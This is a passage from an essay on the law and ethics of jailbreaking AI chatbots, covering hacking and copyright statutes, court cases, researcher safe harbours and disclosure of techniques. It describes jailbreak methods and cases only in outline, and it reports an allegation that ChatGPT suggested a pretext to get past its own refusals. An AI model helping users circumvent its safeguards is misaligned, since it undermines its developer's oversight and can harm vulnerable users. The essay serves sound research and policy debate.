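| Uses a key stolen from another customer | The login | Strong, whatever she asks for |
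| Hides instructions in an email so that someone's assistant sends out their files | The boundary round another person's data | Strong |

The last two rows don't depend on Kilovaty's theory, because they involve somebody else's account or files. His argument makes the most difference in the second row. A classifier is a separate barrier that blocks the answer regardless of what the model would write, so it resembles a gate much more closely than a refusal does.

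Kilovaty also points out that the Act grades some offences by the value of the information, so a misdemeanour can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000. This makes sense for stolen customer records but not for jailbreaks, where the danger of an answer matters more than its price. If free tools already provide the same code, its market value may be zero. The Act can also make an offence a felony on other grounds, such as access in furtherance of another crime. A person who wanted the ransomware for extortion could face that charge if the court accepted that there was unauthorised access.

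Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to find or fix a flaw, avoids harm, and produces information used mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act. It is also a poor fit for some AI research, because a study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not concern a security flaw.

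### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. This is hard to apply to the subscriber's jailbreak, which gives her no access to the model's software or weights. The ransomware she gets is newly generated and probably has no copyright. The ban fits better if a user bypasses a filter to extract a copyrighted novel that the model has memorised, but a court would still have to find that the filter controls access to the novel.

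Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI systems. The Librarian refused the request, although its supporters included security groups and the Justice Department's computer-crime section.

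The reasoning behind this refusal weighs against the claim, which people sometimes make, that it made jailbreaking for research illegal. The Copyright Office found that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, including accounts and terms of service, rather than from the ban on circumvention. An exemption from copyright law would not have restored any suspended accounts. The Office accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to deal with the issue. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

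### Britain, the EU and Japan

British law is broader than American law in some respects. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that a subscriber had consent to use the chatbot but not to jailbreak it, and that this was clear to her from both the terms and the chatbot's refusal. In a 2006 case about a teenager who sent a former employer millions of emails, the High Court held that an email system owner's general consent to receiving messages had limits.

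The subscriber could still argue that the ransomware was not data "held" in any computer before she asked for it. A prosecutor would probably prefer another section of the Act, which forbids making or obtaining a tool intending to use it for a computer crime. That offence depends on what she intends to do with the ransomware, regardless of whether the model refused first.

The Act as Parliament passed it has no defence for researchers who act in good faith. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one.

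EU law gives users more protection. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right, at least where the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. But its preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the model's refusal was a security measure, which raises the American argument about gates again. National laws can go further than the directive, so whether a jailbreak is a crime may differ between member states. The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies and professional users. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attacks, and it does not make a private user's jailbreak an offence.

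Japan's law on unauthorised computer access forbids using another person's password, or entering data or commands to get round an access control, which it defines as a function that checks an identifying code. A subscriber who logs in with her own password and then gets round a content filter probably doesn't break this law, because the filter doesn't check an identifying code.

Japan can still punish a user for what she makes with a chatbot. Its criminal code forbids creating a computer virus without a legitimate reason. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a man from Kawasaki a suspended three-year prison sentence for creating malicious software with the help of several chatbots, after reportedly hiding his purpose from them. The offence was creating the program, so he would have been just as guilty if he had written it without them.

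### Three cases, and what each can decide

In December 2024 Microsoft sued the members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, they used stolen keys to get into customers' accounts on its Azure OpenAI service, built software that bypassed its safeguards, and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Its claims include violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

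This case comes closest to a developer suing over jailbreaks, but the stolen keys make it a poor test of Kilovaty's theory. Using another customer's key is unauthorised access even if every request is harmless, so a complete victory for Microsoft would not establish that the subscriber in the example had broken the law.

In Raine v. OpenAI, the developer is the defendant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that he had misused the service, and pointed to its rules against bypassing safeguards, against use for self-harm, and against use by minors without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

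OpenAI is using the breach of its terms as a defence, to shift responsibility for what the model wrote, rather than to punish a user. The parents reply that the product behaved as OpenAI had designed it to, and their complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext for getting past its refusals. If that is right, the circumvention argument is much weaker, because it is difficult to blame a user for a workaround that the product suggested to him. By 2025 developers had also known for more than two years that people reword requests after a refusal, and a court may expect a company to design for such foreseeable behaviour, particularly when its users are children.

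The Chinese case concerns the two developers who ran Alien Chat, an AI companion app built on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court found that they had written system prompts to get round the model's restrictions so that it would produce sexual content for paying users. They appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai heard the case in January 2026.

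In the Shanghai case, the jailbreak served as evidence that the developers had wanted the sexual content and had not merely failed to prevent it. The defence argued that users had led the conversations and that the developers had only tried to make the characters more lifelike. The court held the people behind the service responsible for what their instructions made the model do. This is almost the reverse of the terms that Pandit and colleagues describe, in which the company passes liability for the answers to the user.

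### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked the leading developers for both a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's policy on reporting flaws, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from bans.

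Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures, because a company that has promised not to sue could still close an account halfway through a study, and a researcher whose account stays open may still fear legal action. To stop ordinary attackers from posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or non-profits vet people for access. Alternatively, companies could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but give researchers a clear explanation and a real chance to appeal.

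They report that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. They also describe people putting off studies, sharing results only with friends, or choosing tamer subjects for fear of a ban. Most of this comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so it is good evidence that the problem exists but does not show how common it is. *Escaping Alignment* did not test the leading commercial models, partly because of such terms.

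Company programmes that invite selected researchers solve only part of the problem. Longpre and colleagues worry that a company may favour people it knows or whose views it likes. For its 2025 bounty on biology jailbreaks, OpenAI chose which applicants could take part and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could help fix a flaw but couldn't freely warn the public about it.

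The clearest progress came in January 2026, when HackerOne, the platform that ran Anthropic's early classifier tests, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to terms that would otherwise forbid it. This deals directly with the hacking laws, since a company that has authorised access to its system can hardly claim the access was unauthorised. But it protects researchers only against the companies that adopt it.

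For the most part, developers still protect only people who get consent beforehand or join a particular programme, such as Anthropic's for reporting jailbreaks of Fable. A company's programme may not cover jailbreaks, however. When Google launched a bounty for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products' feedback buttons.

OpenAI has a route for reporting jailbreaks, but its current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing". This is close to the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. They wanted to protect outsiders who test a product without an invitation, since a company is unlikely to invite the people most likely to embarrass it.

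## When attempting a jailbreak is morally wrong

Something isn't wrong just because a company's terms forbid it. Many arguments about the ethics of jailbreaking are really about misuse, which means using a model for a harmful purpose. Jailbreaking and misuse can each happen without the other.

Henderson and Lemley give phishing emails as an example of misuse without a jailbreak. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into handing over money or a password, can look exactly like an honest one, so no safeguard can reliably block only the phishing emails. A jailbreak could also happen without misuse. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023) describes ChatGPT refusing to explain how to pick a lock, on the grounds that this was illegal. A user who got the explanation through a role-play and then opened her own shed would have jailbroken the model without harming anyone.

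A tenant who asks for help with a letter to her landlord does neither, but a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim probably did both. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trim used jailbroken Claude models as the basis of a commercial tool for attacking computer systems.

Using a model for phishing is wrong even if the model never refuses, and the harm phishing does is no reason to think the woman with the shed acted wrongly. It is harder to decide whether the jailbreak is a further wrong in itself.

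### Broken promises and shared protections

One view is that jailbreaking is wrong even when it does no damage, because users have agreed not to do it. A student's ethical analysis, *Jailbreaking LLMs Using Psychology* (2025), makes this argument in its simplest form. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a fuller account of why promises bind. Roughly, if you knowingly give someone an assurance they want about what you will do, you must do it unless they release you. A developer opens its model to millions of strangers partly because they have given such an assurance, so a user can't excuse a jailbreak just by pointing out that it did no damage.

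Hardly anyone reads the terms of service. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join a fictitious social network, 98 per cent missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child. People can hardly promise a company that they will follow a rule they never noticed. When a model refuses a request, users do at least learn what the company wants, but they still haven't promised to comply.

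The other argument for this view is about fairness. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that those who benefit when others restrict themselves under a common rule owe them the same restraint. Everyone is safer if chatbots don't help poisoners, so a user who jailbreaks a chatbot takes that benefit without doing her share.

But a private jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't directly weaken anyone else's protection. The harm to others is indirect. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges for every 100 harmful ones. If people playing with jailbreaks set off another 10,000 flags, the harmful share falls from 2 to 0.7 per cent, and staff have to search through three times as many flags to find the same 100 harmful exchanges.

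False claims can also hurt people who make the same claims honestly. Kant argued in 1785 that if everyone in need of money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises. Similarly, if enough people pretend to be nurses to get answers about overdoses, the developer will have to train its model to ignore the claim, and real nurses will no longer get those answers either. This is a good argument against lying to a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to jailbreaks that involve no lie.

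### Aim and likely harm

On a second view, only the user's aim and the likely harm matter morally, not the jailbreak itself. This view explains why the woman with the shed seems innocent and the phisher guilty. Kilovaty's proposal to prosecute only a limited set of dangerous jailbreaks is a rough legal counterpart. The likely harm depends partly on the jailbreak's capability gain.

The harm a jailbreak causes doesn't always match the person's intentions. A well-meaning person may post a dangerous technique as a warning, while a spiteful one may ask for a poison and get a recipe that doesn't work. In his later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that a person's intentions usually have no direct bearing on whether an act is permissible, though they matter a great deal to what we should think of the person. On this view, the well-meaning poster may have done something impermissible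 without being a bad person.

A drawback of this view is that it leaves each user to judge the danger of their own request. People are biased in their own favour, and an amateur may not know which detail of an answer would help a poisoner. Some moral philosophers, including Brad Hooker in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), therefore judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. A rule that let people jailbreak whenever they thought it was harmless might work well for swearing and horror stories. It would be a bad rule for biological weapons, because a single mistake could kill many people and very few people need the answer.

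### Scrutiny and freedom of information

Others think jailbreaking is permissible, or even useful. Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984) describes an ethic among early programmers that all information should be free and that people should mistrust authority. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told The Star that jailbreak prompts can give people a sense of control over a new technology and are a kind of warning about it. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a creative practice of deliberately confusing a model so that it behaves in ways its manufacturer did not intend.

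The best argument for this view is that models need outside scrutiny. In their proposal for a safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues cite an audit in which leading developers met, on average, only 25 per cent of the transparency criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that companies can't be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". Outside researchers have found many weaknesses in released models, including the weaker refusals in less-used languages. But this argument supports jailbreaks whose results reach the developer, regulators or the public, and does little to justify one whose results the user never shares.

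Freedom of information is a separate argument, and *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives it some support. In the study, models from seven families were asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models declined 75 per cent of the time, even when the request involved nothing dangerous and the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. If a woman lives under a law that forbids her to travel without a male relative's permission, and she jailbreaks a chatbot that will not explain how to get round it, she does not seem to have wronged anyone. However, the study used invented cases and measured refusals, not whether users should overcome them.

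Freedom of information is a weaker argument for jailbreaking a model to get dangerous instructions. Users rarely need a jailbreak to get information that is already in libraries, and a jailbreak that reveals anything else may give attackers something new. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed a ban on selling poisons because they have useful purposes, but he accepted precautions such as having the seller record the buyer's name and reason for buying. Developers' programmes for vetting biologists and security professionals are similar. Such precautions work only if people with legitimate purposes can still get access, and many small organisations don't qualify for these programmes.

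### The provider's responsibility

A fourth view is that the company that released a breakable system bears the main responsibility. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. With jailbreaks, that will often be the developer, which knows about common attacks, can add protections, and decides whether to release the model.

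The US government acted on something like this view in June 2026, when it directed its order over Fable 5 at Anthropic. CNAS proposes responding to future jailbreaks by changing the model or access to it, from repairing the weakness to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. It proposes no penalties for the people who find jailbreaks.

But Calabresi was asking who should bear a cost, not who has done wrong. Blaming the developer more doesn't require blaming the user less, just as a person who empties a bank vault is still a thief even if the bank carelessly left it open.

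How much a company is to blame for a jailbreak should depend on whether its safeguards were adequate for the danger, not on whether they can be broken, since experts can break every leading model with enough effort. A company that releases a capable model whose safeguards fail against nearly every amateur is much more to blame than one whose safeguards withstood hundreds of hours of expert attack. No company can reasonably be blamed for failing to block a phishing email that looks exactly like an honest one.

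### Five people who attempt a jailbreak

The table applies the four views to five people.

| Person | Agreements and shared protection | Aim and likely harm | Scrutiny and free information | Provider's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | A minor wrong | Fine if the subject is harmless | Fine | Small, because little is at stake |
| Novelist blocked by mistake | Fine if the developer never meant to block the scene | Fine | Fine | The developer should fix the filter |
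| Unauthorised researcher | Wrong without consent | Depends on the precautions | Often admirable | Large if there is no way to get permission |
| Publisher of a working technique | Wrong, because it weakens protection for everyone | Depends on the details and timing | Fine if it exposes a failure the company is hiding | Large if the company ignored a private report |
| Weapon seeker | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, because of the aim | Shared if the protection was poor |

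Suppose the curious user gets a chatbot to swear. She may have broken an agreement, and the company may close her account, but calling her immoral would be excessive. Grosse and Ebert similarly question whether such behaviour should be viewed only as a security matter. If she tries to get instructions for a nerve agent, however, curiosity is a poor reason, because she has no use for the answer and a copy might reach someone who would use it.

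The novelist's case depends on whether the developer meant to block the request. If the developer never meant to block violent fiction, rewording the request isn't a jailbreak, because the model was supposed to answer. If the developer deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, the novelist is getting round a real restriction, though honestly explaining the book is still fair because it gives the model accurate information. But a murder scene only has to convince its readers, so a novelist who keeps pressing until the model supplies a poison that works has obtained something the book doesn't need.

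Longpre and colleagues offer a useful standard for researchers who lack authorisation. They extend the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which requires researchers to avoid harm, to any behaviour that a company's policy normally prohibits. A careful researcher can often test a harmless substitute, as Nikolić and colleagues did when they trained models to refuse maths questions. Permission also matters less when the only organisation that can grant it is the one the research might embarrass.

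Creating or possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the person intended, so a safety test that produces them may break the law even if it is done in good faith. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only one gave guidance on such material. A researcher who wants to test a model's safeguards against producing it should work with an organisation that is legally allowed to handle the results.

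All four views agree that the weapon seeker acts wrongly, but the jailbreak adds little to the wrong. Someone who plans a massacre and gets help from an uncensored model, which needs no jailbreak, acts just as wrongly. The effort to get past refusals is mainly evidence of how determined the person is.

Jailbreaking seems at most a small wrong for people without harmful aims, but it becomes more serious if they lie, the subject is dangerous, or they spread the technique.

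### What the public and researchers think

No survey appears to ask people directly whether jailbreaking is acceptable. The closest is *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), a survey about ChatGPT in which 63.3 per cent of respondents wanted limits on its ability to generate certain content. About 36 per cent thought people could use ChatGPT to attack others. But people can support a limit without thinking it is always wrong to get round it, just as many drivers support speed limits and sometimes break them.

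Grosse and Ebert's survey shows that many people are willing to try to get past a refusal, but it doesn't show that they approve of doing so. Grosse and Ebert asked people for their reasons, but not whether they thought it was right to try.

Researchers don't agree among themselves either. Longpre et al. reported in 2024, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that impressions of what red-teaming was acceptable varied widely, as did views on whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts. An independent researcher would therefore have had trouble finding out which professional norms to follow.

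### Is a failed attempt as bad as a successful one?

Suppose two men send a chatbot the same disguised request for instructions to make a weapon on the same afternoon. One gets an answer, but the other is refused because the service had moved his account to an updated classifier an hour earlier.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) explains why it is hard to say whether the second man is less to blame. We usually think people are to blame only for what they can control. Yet we also blame a murderer more than a gunman whose bullet hits a passing bird instead of his intended victim, though the gunman had no control over the bird. Nagel thought both judgements were too deeply rooted to give up easily.

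Michael Zimmerman's *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) distinguishes how much people are to blame from how many things they are to blame for. Suppose two gunmen each try to kill someone, and one succeeds while the other's bullet hits a passing bird instead. The first is to blame for a death as well as a shooting, but he is no more blameworthy than the second. Similarly, two men who try to jailbreak a model to get a weapon design are equally blameworthy, even if only one obtains it.

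Zimmerman's answer suits jailbreaks particularly well because a model's output is partly random. A person might send the same request 100 times and get 99 refusals before the model answers. It would be odd to think he became a much worse person on the hundredth try, when he did only what he had already done 99 times.

The law often punishes successful crimes more severely than failed attempts. In *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis compared this to a lottery in which everyone who attempts a murder runs the same risk of the heavier penalty, and found it hard to dismiss as unjust. A developer deciding whether to ban someone has less reason to distinguish success from failure, because it wants to prevent the next attempt, which may succeed even if the last one failed.

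A jailbreak can also get past every protection and still be useless because the model's answer is wrong. Legal writers discuss a similar case, in which a would-be poisoner puts sugar in a cup, thinking it is arsenic. He is as ready to kill as a competent poisoner. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That is a sensible test of how well a product is protected but a bad test of blame, since by that standard someone who wanted a weapon and got only school-level chemistry would not have jailbroken anything.

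Not every failed jailbreak attempt is serious. Gideon Yaffe argues in *Attempts* (2010) that if the law may rightly forbid an act, it may also forbid trying to do it. If the wrongness of an attempt comes from the act attempted, then failing to get a chatbot to swear is no worse than succeeding. We can therefore conclude very little from a record of a "jailbreak attempt" on someone's account until we know what the person was trying to achieve.

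Two failed attempts can also differ more from each other than from a successful one. A refusal gives people a chance to stop. Someone who asks for something terrible in a bad moment and drops it when the model refuses shows much less commitment than someone who rewrites the request 50 times.

### Publishing a working technique

Once a jailbreaker publishes a technique, the harm depends on what strangers do with it. If 100,000 people read the post and one in 10,000 wants to do serious damage, the jailbreaker has helped ten dangerous people, along with any defenders who read it. Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels differently about it from a bystander. A jailbreaker whose post led to an attack should feel at least what the driver feels, and should also ask whether the attack was foreseeable, as it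 usually is when the audience is large and the subject is dangerous.

Security researchers have faced this problem with software flaws for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the company a deadline to fix it, and then publishes. The deadline stops the company from ignoring the report indefinitely.

Companies are now shortening these deadlines. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 the company will normally allow 30 days for serious flaws it reports in someone else's software and 45 for less serious ones, instead of 90. If nobody replies, it will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days. Once a fix is available, it will wait another 30 days before sharing the full technical details. Anthropic explains that AI has made it more likely that somebody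 else will find the same flaw, so secrecy protects people for less time.

The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks of Claude, but the reasoning partly applies to them, because two people may easily think of similar prompts. But jailbreaks warrant more caution for two reasons. Software users can protect themselves by installing an update, while the people a jailbreak might harm may never have used the model and have nothing to update. Fixes for jailbreaks are also less complete. Shen and colleagues found that a little rewording can make a blocked prompt work again, so a prompt published after the fix may still help attackers.

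A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who publishes as soon as one company has fixed the problem leaves the other companies' customers, and bystanders, exposed. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with nearly identical wording on several services. One of them, "Inception", affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, among others. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several companies, as researchers use AI to examine the same widely used software.

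Reporting a jailbreak is harder than it needs to be. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems they examined allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. They think this confusion contributes to people posting jailbreaks on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". They have built a system called FLARE-AI that can send one report to several developers and coordinators. A person who has tried to report a jailbreak without success is less to blame for going public, but they can do so without posting the whole prompt.

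CNAS's scale for the severity of jailbreaks takes into account how much detail is public. It distinguishes between a technique that one skilled team can use, a technique described openly, and a prompt that anyone can copy. An author can often make the same point without publishing the full prompt, by naming the affected models, the type of weakness and the measured success rate. The full prompt can go to the developers and to researchers who need to check the result. But Longpre and colleagues warn that when researchers share findings only with close contacts, fewer people can reproduce the work and the public learns about serious problems later.

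In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published an automated technique for refining jailbreaks using only a system's responses, and CNAS says it made jailbreaks easier to find. Using such a method still takes more skill than copying a prompt, and developers need to know about it to defend against it. CNAS wants the American agencies CAISI and the NSA to authorise public disclosure of jailbreaks in future. These agencies could weigh risks that a lone researcher can't see, but they might delay a finding that embarrassed the government or a company it relied on.

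Private reporting can also fail. A security researcher who had described seven jailbreaks in July told Anthropic about the two that worked on Claude, and the company marked them as resolved, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November, he retried the Inception jailbreak and found that the same prompts still worked. He says the company did not answer his emails. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, he was right to tell the public that the fix had failed, because people who rely on a company's safety claims need to know when they are false. Publishing the prompts would also have put pressure on Anthropic, but it would have made them available to anyone who wanted the dangerous answers.

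In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who had publicised the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, decided to withhold a technique. Withholding a technique keeps it from people who couldn't have found it themselves. Giving the developer the details protects the public for longer, because otherwise the weakness remains until someone less careful finds it. Outsiders can't check whether a withheld technique works, just as they can't check Amazon's unpublished report on Fable 5.
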